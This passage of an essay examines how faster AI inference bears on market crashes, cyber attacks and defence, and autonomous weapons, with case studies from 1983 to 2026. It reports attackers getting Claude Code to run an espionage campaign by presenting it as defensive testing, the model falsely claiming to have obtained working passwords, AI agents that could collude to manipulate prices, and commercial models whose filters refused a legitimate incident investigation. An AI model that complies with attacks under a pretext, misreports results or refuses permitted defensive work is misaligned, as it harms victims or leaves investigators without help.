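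Regulators are already preparing for wider use of AI trading agents. In June 2026, the Bank of England's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, warned that these agents could make price swings worse if they reacted in unison, and might need new regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). The Bank is exploring "kill switches" for trading (Computer Weekly, 2026, *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*). In November, its Financial Policy Committee gave a similar warning about agents at different institutions that respond to similar information (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*). Jonathan Hall, a member of the committee, added that agents might collude (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

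The agents wouldn't need to communicate to collude. Researchers at the Wharton business school simulated AI programs trading with each other and found that the programs could gradually come to manipulate prices just by responding to one another's trades. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes the likely victims as investors who buy because prices are rising. This evidence comes from a simulation, and neither it nor the Bank's warnings isolate the effect of faster inference.

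Language models are much too slow for the races in London. At 750 tokens per second, one token takes about 1,300 microseconds, at least 130 times the usual winning margin. An AI agent is more likely to act as the mutual fund did in 2010, deciding on a large sale that faster programs then carry out.

Faster inference could still matter if many agents make the same decision. Suppose 100 funds use the same model, and each fund's agent decides to sell $40 million of shares after the same headline. Together they would sell $4 billion, about as much as the fund sold in 2010. If the agents took one to thirty minutes to read the news and check their conclusions, buyers would have half an hour to absorb the sales, but if they all finished within ten seconds, the sales would arrive almost at once.

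The survey suggests shared systems are common. Outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that firms consider most important, and three companies account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships firms reported. Only 24% of firms said they understood these outside systems in depth. If a supplier made its model faster or introduced an error, the behavior of many firms could change on the same day.

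No public report seems to link AI agents to a market crash yet. The reported incidents are smaller and more like Knight's failure. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes* (2026) describes a trading bot that sent someone $250,000 instead of a small tip. A spending limit would have stopped that payment at any inference speed.

### Nobody can halt the open web

The safeguards that work against crashes depend on the exchange. It receives every order for its market, so it can detect when buyers are disappearing. It can halt all trading at once and reopen with an auction. It can also identify which firm sent each order and sometimes cancel trades afterwards. Even so, the US stock market needs common rules, because the same shares trade on 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues.

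On the open web, an agent might read a page on one company's server, pay through another and send messages through a third. No company sees all of these actions or can pause them together. It is also unclear what a circuit breaker should measure. A 7% fall in a market's price means roughly the same thing to everyone, but there is no similar measure for detecting that thousands of agents are emptying shops of medicine or spreading a false report.

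Parts of the web do have an operator. A marketplace can pause its own sales, and a payment network can limit how quickly agents spend money. The closest equivalent to a trading halt would be an AI company stopping every agent on its servers, but other companies' agents and open models on private machines would keep running. A sudden stop could also leave thousands of tasks half finished, including some that other people were relying on.

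Recovery would also be harder with AI agents. The companies in the S&P 500 were worth about as much at 3:08 p.m. on 6 May 2010 as they had been at 2:32, which gave buyers a reason to return once they had time to look. Kirilenko and colleagues thought such crashes probably do little lasting harm to how markets allocate money. If a group of agents publishes private medical records, a five-second pause might limit how many get out, but nothing will make the published records private again.

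## Who gains when cyber attackers and defenders both speed up?

A stock exchange can halt all trading in its market, but a company with an intruder in its network has to find and stop the intruder itself. Supporters of fast agents expect speed to help with this. The intruder can buy equally fast agents, so the outcome depends on whether speed shortens the company's work or the intruder's work more.

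The gap between an agent's check and its action lasts seconds. Security teams also worry about two much longer gaps. One runs from the disclosure of a software flaw until an organisation repairs it, and the other from a break-in until the organisation contains the intrusion.

### Forty-three days to install a fix

When a software maker announces a flaw, it usually releases a fix, called a patch, which each organisation then has to install. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have already exploited. According to CyberScoop, the more than 13,000 organisations covered by Verizon's 2026 breach report fully patched only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43.

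The research draws on more than a billion repair records from Qualys, which sells software for managing security flaws (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*). The number of flaws is part of the problem. *Security Stagflation*, from the Center for Internet Security, reports that the median organisation faced about 50% more critical flaws than the year before.

Attackers are much quicker. In *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, estimates that the mean time to exploit a flaw fell to −7 days in 2025, meaning that attacks began, on average, a week before the patch came out (Kutscher, 2026). Even an organisation that installed every patch instantly would have been vulnerable for that week.

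Most organisations aren't among the first victims, however, so patching sooner still protects them. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (June 2026) warned that AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks. The directive gives US civilian agencies three days to deal with the most urgent flaws, defined as those that are reachable from the internet, already being exploited and open to automated attack. An earlier order allowed 15 days. Agencies that can't install a fix in time must disable the system or take it off the internet, according to iTnews' *US gov shortens cyber fix window to three days*.

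The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities* reports that only 1% of flaws at one agency CISA studied needed a fix this quickly. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said a 24-hour deadline wouldn't be feasible for most agencies, according to *CISA Tells US Agencies to Fix Security Bugs* (2026). Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt the new timetable, so it is too early to know how many can meet it.

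### Minutes to spread, days to notice

Most data on how quickly events unfold after a break-in come from companies that sell protection against break-ins. CrowdStrike (2026) sells software that detects intruders, while Mandiant and Unit 42, a division of Palo Alto Networks, sell investigations. *Fight back faster* (2026) reports Unit 42's findings from more than 750 major incidents.

| Interval after the break-in | Time | Measured by |
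|---|---|---|
| Criminals move from the first machine to others | 29 minutes on average, 27 seconds at the fastest | CrowdStrike |
| Intruders start to take data | As little as 72 minutes | Unit 42 |
| Someone detects the intruder | Median of 14 days | Mandiant |

CrowdStrike's figure implies that the first interval, which it calls "breakout time", averaged about 48 minutes in 2024. In one case it saw, data theft began within four minutes.

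Mandiant's median comes from its own investigations of targeted attacks during 2025. It was 11 days the year before. The figure includes espionage cases, where the intruder tries to stay hidden and the median was 122 days. Ransomware attackers soon demand money, so their typical victim probably discovers the intrusion sooner than the table suggests.

Some criminals break into a network and pass the access to another group. Mandiant found that the median time before this hand-off fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The widely repeated 22-second figure is so low because the first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in, not because anyone reacts that quickly. The pattern appeared in only 9% of investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

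CrowdStrike credits AI with speeding up attackers, but Kutscher doesn't consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, because the vast majority still came from basic human and system failures. That year's figures are therefore better evidence of how slow defenders are than of how much fast AI helps attackers.

### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

The first well-documented exception came in September 2025, when Anthropic detected a campaign by what it believes is a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. The operators got the model to cooperate by presenting the work as defensive testing. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work.

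At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, several per second. Many copies of Claude Code were working in parallel on several targets, so no single agent was necessarily very fast. After detecting the campaign, Anthropic spent ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims. It hasn't said how long the campaign ran before it was detected.

In Anthropic's example timings, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours to find a weakness and prepare to use it, and a person then took 2 to 10 minutes to review the findings and approve the next stage. Claude later spent 2 to 6 hours collecting and sorting data, and the person spent 5 to 20 minutes on that stage.

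The attackers lost very little time by having a person review Claude's work. If Claude's part of the first stage had gone ten times faster, the whole stage, including the human review, would have taken about 8 to 34 minutes, which is more than seven times faster. The real gain from faster inference would be smaller, because Claude spent some of its time waiting for tools.

The operators lost time to Claude's mistakes. It sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a discovery, so they had to check its results.

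### Ten hours instead of two weeks

Later intrusions have been quicker. In a ransomware case described in Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, a human attacker set the objectives and AI agents did the rest in less than 10 hours, work that Unit 42 estimates would have taken skilled people about two weeks. The security firm Sygnia reported that a lone attacker used AI to complete in 72 hours an attack that would normally take weeks (Muncaster, 2026, *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target*). Agents also reportedly reached Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, October 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*).

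These time savings matter because of how long victims take to notice an attack. If a victim takes 14 days, a two-week attack is just finishing when it is noticed, and a slightly faster defender could interrupt it. A 10-hour attack would have ended almost two weeks earlier.

Once an attack is short enough to finish before the victim notices, though, further speed gains the attacker very little. Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA, stole data* (2026) reports that David Kennedy, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, told CNN about an unnamed customer whose data AI agents had stolen and encrypted within 14 minutes. The company noticed about four and a half hours later, when its systems began to fail. If this one responder's account is right, agents running at a tenth of the speed would have taken 140 minutes and still finished more than two hours before the company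 noticed.

The break-in at Hugging Face, the model-hosting site, was slower than its reputation suggests. OpenAI's agents, running GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, carried it out between 9 and 13 July 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026) describes "thousands of small decisions at machine speed" and counts 17,613 actions. Over five days, that averages two or three actions a minute, compared with five a minute for the slow agent in the earlier examples, though the rate spiked on the third day.

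The agents moved through several of Hugging Face's internal systems over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that it had lost time waiting for a person to look.

### When both sides get the same speedup

An old industry target, the "1-10-60 rule", gave defenders one minute to detect an intrusion, 10 to investigate it and 60 to remediate it, according to Hacklido's *The 29-Minute Breakout* (2026). A defender who needs 60 minutes to contain an intruder would be too late to stop one who needs 30 to reach the company's data.

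| | Attacker | Defender | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original speeds | 30 min | 60 min | Attacker wins by 30 minutes |
| Both twice as fast | 15 min | 30 min | Attacker wins by 15 minutes |
| Only the defender twice as fast | 30 min | 30 min | Level |

Doubling both speeds leaves the defender no better off. The attacker's lead shrinks from 30 minutes to 15, but an attacker who works twice as fast can take as much data in 15 minutes as in 30 before.

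Faster inference won't speed up both sides equally, because it shortens only the model's own time, not the time spent waiting for tools, networks and people. Suppose both sides use 20 minutes of model time. The attacker also spends 10 minutes waiting, and the defender spends 40, mostly to reach someone who can approve a shutdown. A defender who has approved certain responses in advance waits only 5 minutes.

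| | Ordinary model | Model ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 30 min | 12 min |
| Defence that waits for approval | 60 min | 42 min |
| Defence with approval in advance | 25 min | 7 min |

With the slower model, the defender who waits for approval takes twice as long as the attacker, and with the faster model, three and a half times as long. The prepared defender finishes first at either speed. As models get faster, model time matters less, and the winner is the side that spends less time on steps a faster model doesn't shorten, such as waiting for approval.

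At the moment, that side is usually the attacker. The intruders Anthropic reported needed minutes of human approval for hours of AI work, while many victims need hours or days to notice an intrusion. An attacker also accepts risks that a defender can't, because a mistaken command does the attacker little harm, while the defender has to keep a business running.

The best evidence that AI can speed up a defender's work comes from the same break-in at Hugging Face. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that language models helped detect the intruder by connecting separate warning signs. Other AI agents then went through the log of attacker actions in hours instead of the usual days.

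Some of the delay came from model refusals, which faster inference would not have prevented. Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters rejected the attack data because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it ran on its own machines, and now recommends having such a model ready before an attack.

### A patch in 45 minutes

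Repairing flaws before anyone exploits them avoids this race. From 2023 to 2025, the US military research agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built systems that found and repaired software flaws without human help. *SoK* (2026), a study of the contest, calls it the largest such contest to date.

In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, seven systems searched 54 million lines of real code in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. Together they found 54 (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), according to *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They submitted patches in 45 minutes on average and spent about $152 per task. A year earlier, the semifinalists had found 37% of the planted flaws and repaired 25%.

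The systems also found 18 real flaws that the organisers hadn't planted. CyberScoop reported that they produced patches for 11 of the 12 in Java programs but for none of the six in C. In a follow-up that ended in March 2026, the finalists worked with the maintainers of important open-source software and found another 83 flaws, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Today's models are much stronger than those in the 2025 final, so such systems can probably do better now.

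Forty-five minutes is about 1,400 times shorter than Verizon's 43 days, but the contest timed the writing of a patch, while Verizon timed how long organisations took to install patches that others had written. Before installation, the software's maintainers have to review the patch and test that it doesn't break anything. Each organisation may then test it with its own systems, get approval, wait for a time when it can restart them and install it on every machine. A model can help write the tests, but that doesn't shorten a test that has to run overnight. Even if writing the patch took no time, a repair that takes weeks would finish only 45 minutes sooner.

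Faster discovery can make the backlog of unrepaired flaws worse. The Center for Internet Security argues that reports of flaws are multiplying while the capacity to repair them stagnates, and that backlogs have already forced some reporting programmes to close, including the one for cURL, a widely used program for transferring data. Like people who supervise agents, maintainers can be given more to review than they can handle. Tools that send a working patch with each report reduce that work, but maintainers still have to decide whether to trust the patch.

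A quick patch can also come after an attacker has broken in, and "applying a patch generally does not evict a threat actor," as CISA said when it announced its directive. The directive therefore requires agencies to check the most seriously exposed systems for signs of a break-in as well as patch them.

### The price of a false alarm

Unit 42, which sells defences against AI-driven attacks, recommends automatic containment. When a company's software detects an intruder, it would cancel passwords and other credentials, freeze software releases and isolate cloud accounts all at once. If the alarm is false, the company locks out its own staff and halts their work. There seem to be no public figures on how often this happens or what it costs.

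A simple rule shows what the decision depends on. If p is the probability that an alarm is real, automatic containment is worthwhile when

p × loss prevented > (1 − p) × cost of a needless shutdown

Suppose containment would prevent a $5 million loss and a needless shutdown costs $50,000. Then the company should act on any alarm with more than about a 1% chance of being real. This low threshold favors automation if the alarms are reliable enough to meet it. But if the company gets 1,000 alarms a month and only one is real, shutting down every time would cost about $50 million to prevent a $5 million loss. An attacker who knew about the policy could also set off alarms on purpose to make the company shut down its own systems.

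The company could start with a smaller step, such as locking one account for ten minutes. If each lock costs $100, responding to all 999 false alarms this way costs about $100,000 a month. The lock is easy to undo, so a program can impose it immediately while a person or a slower model decides whether the alarm justifies a full shutdown. This only works if the lock contains the intruder, and an intruder with several stolen accounts may switch to another.

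Some security specialists would rather make attacks harder than speed up the response. Emily Long, who runs the cloud security company Edera, argues that unless a system's design limits what an intruder can reach, defenders are "just running faster on the same treadmill". The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* draws a similar lesson from the Hugging Face case. It considers the attacker's speed and autonomy new but its techniques familiar, and recommends giving each program short-lived credentials and only the permissions it needs.

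Expiry is the weaker of these two protections against a fast attacker. A credential that lasts 15 minutes may be useless to a person who steals it, but an agent could take a lot of data in that time. However fast attackers are, they can't use a permission that the program never had. In Unit 42's ransomware case, the agents got through most of the company's defences in under 10 hours, but they couldn't plant a backdoor through the code that configures its cloud systems, because strict controls blocked unapproved changes to that code.

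## Autonomous weapons and the time left for human decision

Militaries have used automatic defences since at least the 1980s because some attacks arrive before anyone could choose a response. They do this even though the case for waiting until a person decides should be stronger for weapons than for any other machine. A mistaken missile launch can kill people and cannot be undone, whereas a mistaken cyber defence may lock staff out of their accounts for ten minutes.

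### Half a minute to stop a missile

An anti-ship missile that skims the waves stays hidden below the horizon until it is close. With both heights in metres, a ship's radar can first detect it at roughly:

distance in km = 4.1 × (√radar height + √missile height)

For a radar 20 metres up, the horizon hides a missile flying at 5 metres until it is about 27.5 km away. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 92 seconds, and one flying at 900 metres per second covers it in 31.

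The crew can't spend all of that time deciding:

time to decide = time to impact − time to detect and classify − time the interceptor needs

If the ship takes 8 seconds to detect and classify a missile and must fire at least 15 seconds before impact, the crew has 69 seconds to decide about the slower missile and 8 seconds about the faster one. If four fast missiles arrive together, the crew has 2 seconds for each. Tank crews have even less time. A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 metres away can arrive in about a third of a second, which is hardly longer than a person needs to press a button when a light comes on.

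Defending against incoming fire is the strongest case for fast machines in war, and even Paul Scharre, who has warned for years about the speed of autonomous weapons, accepts it. Scharre led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on these weapons. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he describes a mode on US warships in which the crew activates the defences and the machine detects and shoots down whatever is coming. In that narrow area, he says, people "just can't be in the loop".

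The usual targets also make this use easier to defend. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), reports that militaries typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present. A human operator supervises almost all of these weapons in real time.

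Automatic defences can also fail to fire. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, recounts how an Iraqi Scud missile killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia in 1991. The Patriot missile defence system failed to intercept the Scud because it lost precision when it ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew of the fault and had written a fix, but hadn't made it a priority.

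An autonomous weapon doesn't need a language model. It may use AI, but it can also be as simple as a mine. The older ship defences work from radar measurements and programmed rules, so the inference speedups described earlier don't make them faster.

### Who acts when the time runs out

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) distinguishes three levels of human control. A weapon with a human "in the loop" stops and waits for approval. A weapon with a human "on the loop" keeps going unless the person intervenes. If the human is "out of the loop", nobody can supervise the weapon and step in before it acts.

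These levels have no standard times attached. In the example of the fast missile, they would work like this:

| Human role | Time available after detection | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each attack | Up to 8 seconds | The ship doesn't fire |
| Can stop attacks | Up to 8 seconds if the system waits, 0 if it fires at once | The ship fires |
| None after activation | 0 seconds | The ship fires |

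The same person might have hours to approve an attack on a fixed ammunition depot, because the time available depends largely on the target. If that time runs out, what happens next depends on the level of control.

The supervisor in the middle row can stop attacks but may have no chance to prevent the first one, because the system can fire before the person has understood the situation. If the system fires every 3 seconds and the supervisor takes 12 seconds to recognise a mistake and stop it, four more shots follow the first. Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a system can do before anyone corrects it. In the worst case, an autonomous weapon keeps attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, and others of the same type do the same because they share the flaw.

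A weapon that waits for a person to approve each attack limits a failure to one attack at a time, as long as the person refuses the bad ones. Scharre adds that people also make mistakes in war and sometimes deliberately commit atrocities.

### Could a war start the way a market crashes?

Scharre's larger worry is a "flash war", in which opposing systems respond to each other so quickly that the fighting escalates before leaders can intervene. The idea comes directly from trading crashes such as the one in 2010. *A Million Mistakes a Second*, his 2018 article in Foreign Policy, points out that battlefields have no equivalent of the circuit breakers in markets.

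Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, asked how the United States would respond if its rivals' machines made bad decisions but made them faster. A military that distrusts automation might adopt it anyway to avoid losing. Each side's systems would then face enemy systems they had never encountered in testing, since enemies don't share their software. A defensive move could be treated as an attack by the other side's systems, and there may be dozens of exchanges before a president hears about the first.

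As in the 2010 crash, the harm could come from how the systems affect each other, so a military could thoroughly test each of its own systems and still miss the danger. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law extends the comparison to software that advises commanders. People would still give the orders, but if both sides rely on fast advice about each other's moves, the advice could escalate as well.

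The comparison is weakest where weapons take time to arrive. Suppose two sides make ten moves in turn, each one a response to the last, and each attack has been prepared in advance:

| Attack | Time to arrive | Ten moves with 10-minute decisions | Ten moves with 1-second decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles | 20 min | 5 h | 3 h 20 min |
| Short-range drones | 1 min | 1 h 50 min | 10 min |
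| Cyber attacks | 1 s | 1 h 40 min | 20 s |

Instant decisions shorten the cyber exchange by a factor of 300 but the missile exchange by only a third, which still leaves leaders more than three hours to call each other. A flash war is therefore most plausible in cyberspace and at short range, where decisions take up most of the time.

Scharre largely agrees. In the interview, Scharre expects a missile exchange to last hours and even a fast ground invasion to take days, because AI won't make aircraft or missiles fly much faster. Scharre expects fighting to become too fast for human control in perhaps 30 or 40 years, and much sooner in cyber conflict. In that forecast, armies are slow to equip and reorganise themselves, and faster models may do little to speed this up.

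*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) doubts that war will be fought "at machine speed", joking that this is ten years away "and it always will be". It observes that armies have become more dependent on information systems and have more trouble coordinating. *AI and Autonomy in War*, from the US research organisation CNA, argues that common fears about autonomous weapons ignore how militaries use them, as one part of a larger process with other controls. That process could catch a mistaken target before a strike, but it offers less protection against escalation, because each side may follow its own procedures correctly and still alarm the other.

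Nobody can halt a battle from outside, but each military can limit its own machines. A drone swarm could, for instance, return fire twice and then wait for new orders. According to Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre, Scharre considers a total ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic but circuit breakers like this vital. But a side whose weapons pause may lose to one whose weapons don't. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests an agreement on sharing information about autonomous military systems, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement between navies. This could help leaders recognise when something was an accident, if they have time to talk during the fighting.

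### Can faster analysis give commanders more time?

One reply to Scharre is that faster software can give people more time to think. In the missile example, the ship took 8 seconds to detect and classify the threat, which left the crew 8 seconds to decide. If better software detected and classified it in 2 seconds, the crew would have 14. Scharre makes a similar case for some uses of AI in nuclear warning, where leaders may have only minutes to decide and automation could process the data sooner and check it against more sources.

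The reply depends on commanders using the time they gain to make decisions. They could instead use it to fire sooner or handle more targets. Four well-known cases show what people did with the time they had, and whether a faster machine would have helped.

### One minute for a Patriot crew

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. Ten days later, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot. CNAS (2017), a Washington research centre, cites both incidents among the unhappy lessons from decades of experience with highly automated weapons.

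The British Ministry of Defence's 2004 inquiry into the Tornado found that the Patriot system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars, and that the jet's own identification signal was probably not working. The battery's crew believed they were under attack, and they had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if they had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

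Faster classification would have given this crew the wrong answer sooner. They needed a few more seconds of radar data, and a faster computer could not have made that data arrive earlier because it depended on the aircraft's movement. But if the contact had been a real missile, a crew that held fire for more evidence might have died.

The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005. It found that the system operated largely automatically, in a way suited to heavy missile attacks. But Iraq fired few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, many within view of several batteries. Automatic operation is much harder to justify when almost everything in the sky is friendly, because with millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, even a one-in-a-million error is likely to happen. The board recommended giving operators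 more control.

### Three minutes and forty seconds on the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian fighter. The ship had an automated defence system called Aegis, but people identified the target and the captain chose to fire.

According to the US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, the captain decided to attack 3 minutes and 40 seconds after first learning that the aircraft might be a threat. For much of that time, he was also directing a gun battle with Iranian boats. The ship's recordings show that the airliner was climbing and sending a civilian code, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them and associated it with a military code. The investigators blamed stress and concluded that crew members who expected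 an attack had unconsciously distorted the data to fit that expectation.

Of the four cases, this one best supports the view that machines can help. Aegis had the correct altitude throughout, and a program that alerted the captain that the aircraft was climbing might have saved 290 lives. The program wouldn't have needed to be especially fast, because comparing two altitude readings takes a computer almost no time.

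*Machine Failing* places more of the blame on design. It argues that the Navy's way of buying software kept users from shaping it until too late, which left crews with confusing displays and set them up to fail. After the shooting, military leaders recommended redesigning the Aegis displays so that a commander could quickly take in vital data such as altitude. On this account, the crew erred under pressure that better software could have reduced.

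### A false alarm in 1983

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty in a bunker near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. According to his 2017 obituary in the New York Times, he decided after about five minutes that it was probably a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

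According to Scharre, Petrov knew that the satellite system was new and might not work, and thought that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. He also called the operators of the ground radars, which should have been able to detect missiles coming over the horizon, and the operators had seen nothing. He made his judgement in serious doubt, and later put the odds of a real attack at about even.

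A language model today might produce the same objections. In five minutes it could write about 18,000 tokens of analysis at 60 tokens per second, or about 225,000 at 750 tokens per second. Either analysis would still rest on the same faulty satellite data until someone checked the radars. As Scharre points out, nobody can train or test a model on real surprise nuclear attacks, so nobody would know how far to trust its conclusion.

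Scharre would use AI more narrowly, to argue that the alarm is false. The model could list possible causes, such as a loaded training tape or the launch of a research rocket, for people to check. A faster model would produce that list sooner and leave more of the five minutes for telephone calls. If a military instead let the model's assessment trigger a response, faster inference would take away the time Petrov used to find reasons to doubt the alarm.

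How much the extra time matters depends on how much there was to begin with. Suppose a model that took 10 seconds to analyse a threat now takes 1, and the people in charge receive all 9 seconds:

| Decision | Time people had | Gain from 9 more seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Fast anti-ship missile (example) | 8 s | 113% |
| Patriot crew, 2003 | About 60 s | 15% |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | 220 s | 4% |
| Petrov, 1983 | About 300 s | 3% |

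Faster inference would therefore add the most time for decisions about incoming missiles, where people have already automated much of the work. In the three historical cases, the quality of the information mattered far more than time.

### Twenty seconds in Gaza

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli military had used an AI system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza for assassination. The report drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers said the military knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

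The Israeli military disputed this account, saying that it doesn't use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that its databases are only tools for analysts, who must examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous and no public inquiry has tested their claims, so the 20-second figure is testimony about some reviews at one stage of the war, not a measured average.

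If the testimony is accurate, the machine's speed didn't force anyone to decide in 20 seconds. The officer spoke of handling dozens of targets a day. Reviewing fifty targets for 20 seconds each would take about 17 minutes, while a ten-hour shift would allow 12 minutes for each. Officers said their superiors pressed them to produce more targets, and a fast system let them meet that demand. At an error rate of 10%, about five of those fifty people would be wrongly marked, and checking whether each person was male would catch few of these errors.

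Formally, a human was in the loop, since a person approved each target. The short reviews resemble the approval fatigue of Claude Code's testers, except that here the institution reportedly accepted them. The case is also the clearest counterexample to the hope that faster analysis will leave commanders more time, because the time saved apparently went into more strikes.

Officers also said that the military sometimes bombed a house hours after learning that a target had gone home, without checking again, and that the target had sometimes left. This is a TOCTOU failure, and it happened with families in the building. A second check just before the strike might have helped, but a model that answered in a tenth of a second would not have.

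### How little of the delay is the model's

A military decision includes many delays besides inference. A satellite or drone has to collect an image and send it to the ground. Analysts examine it, lawyers and commanders may review the proposed attack, someone passes the order to a unit, and the weapon has to reach the target. Scharre says that the US Army needs hours to turn satellite images into targeting information for its artillery, and that it wants to reduce this to minutes.

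Suppose the whole process takes two hours, and a model runs for 30 seconds of that. Making the model ten times faster would save 27 seconds, or about 0.4% of the total. Using a model to do an analyst's 40 minutes of work in 30 seconds would save about a third. The large gains in speed come from replacing human steps, which are also the steps where someone might notice a mistake.

Inference matters more after the other steps shrink. If the process takes two minutes and the model still needs 30 seconds, the same speedup saves 27 seconds out of 120, or more than a fifth. Commanders might then see the remaining human review as the main obstacle, much as software users see permission checks.

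Outsiders can't tell how close any military is to that point. There seem to be no public figures for the inference time of targeting systems now in use, how long people spend on each recommendation, or how often they reject one. Militaries also generally don't publish how long an operator has to cancel an automatic attack, and an enemy could plan around that figure if they did. Without these numbers, outsiders can't test whether faster models have given commanders more time or less.

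### The Red Cross's case for limits

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. Other autonomous weapons would be legal within limits on their targets, on the area, duration and scale of their use, and on the presence of civilians. A person would have to supervise them and be able to intervene and switch them off in time. Most ship and missile defences could probably meet these conditions.

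The laws of war require people to judge whether an attack is lawful, but a person who has activated an autonomous weapon no longer chooses the target or the moment of the strike. The ICRC therefore considers the attack to begin at activation. The commander has to judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, including how circumstances might change between activation and the strike.

A missile will still be a missile 30 seconds later, but the legal status of a person or building can change. Attacking a soldier becomes illegal if the soldier surrenders or is wounded, and a school that fighters are using as a base may become an ordinary school again when they leave. These changes can happen during a six-hour search however quickly the weapon's processor recognises a target, so limiting how long the weapon searches reduces the risk of an illegal attack in a way that faster inference can't.

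Opponents can answer that a good enough sensor would detect the surrender, and that a fast machine might detect it sooner than a frightened soldier would. The ICRC replies that a generalised target profile can't cover the endless variety of human behaviour in war. Its proposals exclude software that only advises people, such as the system Abraham described.

### The 2026 talks in Geneva

In October 2023, the UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross called on states to negotiate and conclude a treaty by 2026 (Global Issues, *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). States did not decide whether to begin negotiating until November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any party can block an agreement.

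Most states at the conference wanted a mandate for a binding treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations, and in October a coalition of 50 states that also included France, Germany and Italy had called for a strict mandate. Russia, the United States and Israel were among those that opposed a timetable for binding rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarizes Guardian reporting. The United States largely prefers to let each state impose its own controls under existing law.

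According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the conference ended before dawn on Saturday 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to make it binding. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was weakened overnight. At about 2 a.m. it still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by 3:30. Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, blames the United States as well as Russia.

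The UN's disarmament chief called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that others might see it less favorably. Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate one outside the convention, where no opponent could veto it, but it wouldn't bind Russia or the United States unless they joined. Three days after the talks, in a statement to the UN Security Council, Spoljaric insisted that no weapon should take the conduct of war beyond human control (*ICRC president*, 2026).

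### What Washington and Beijing have promised

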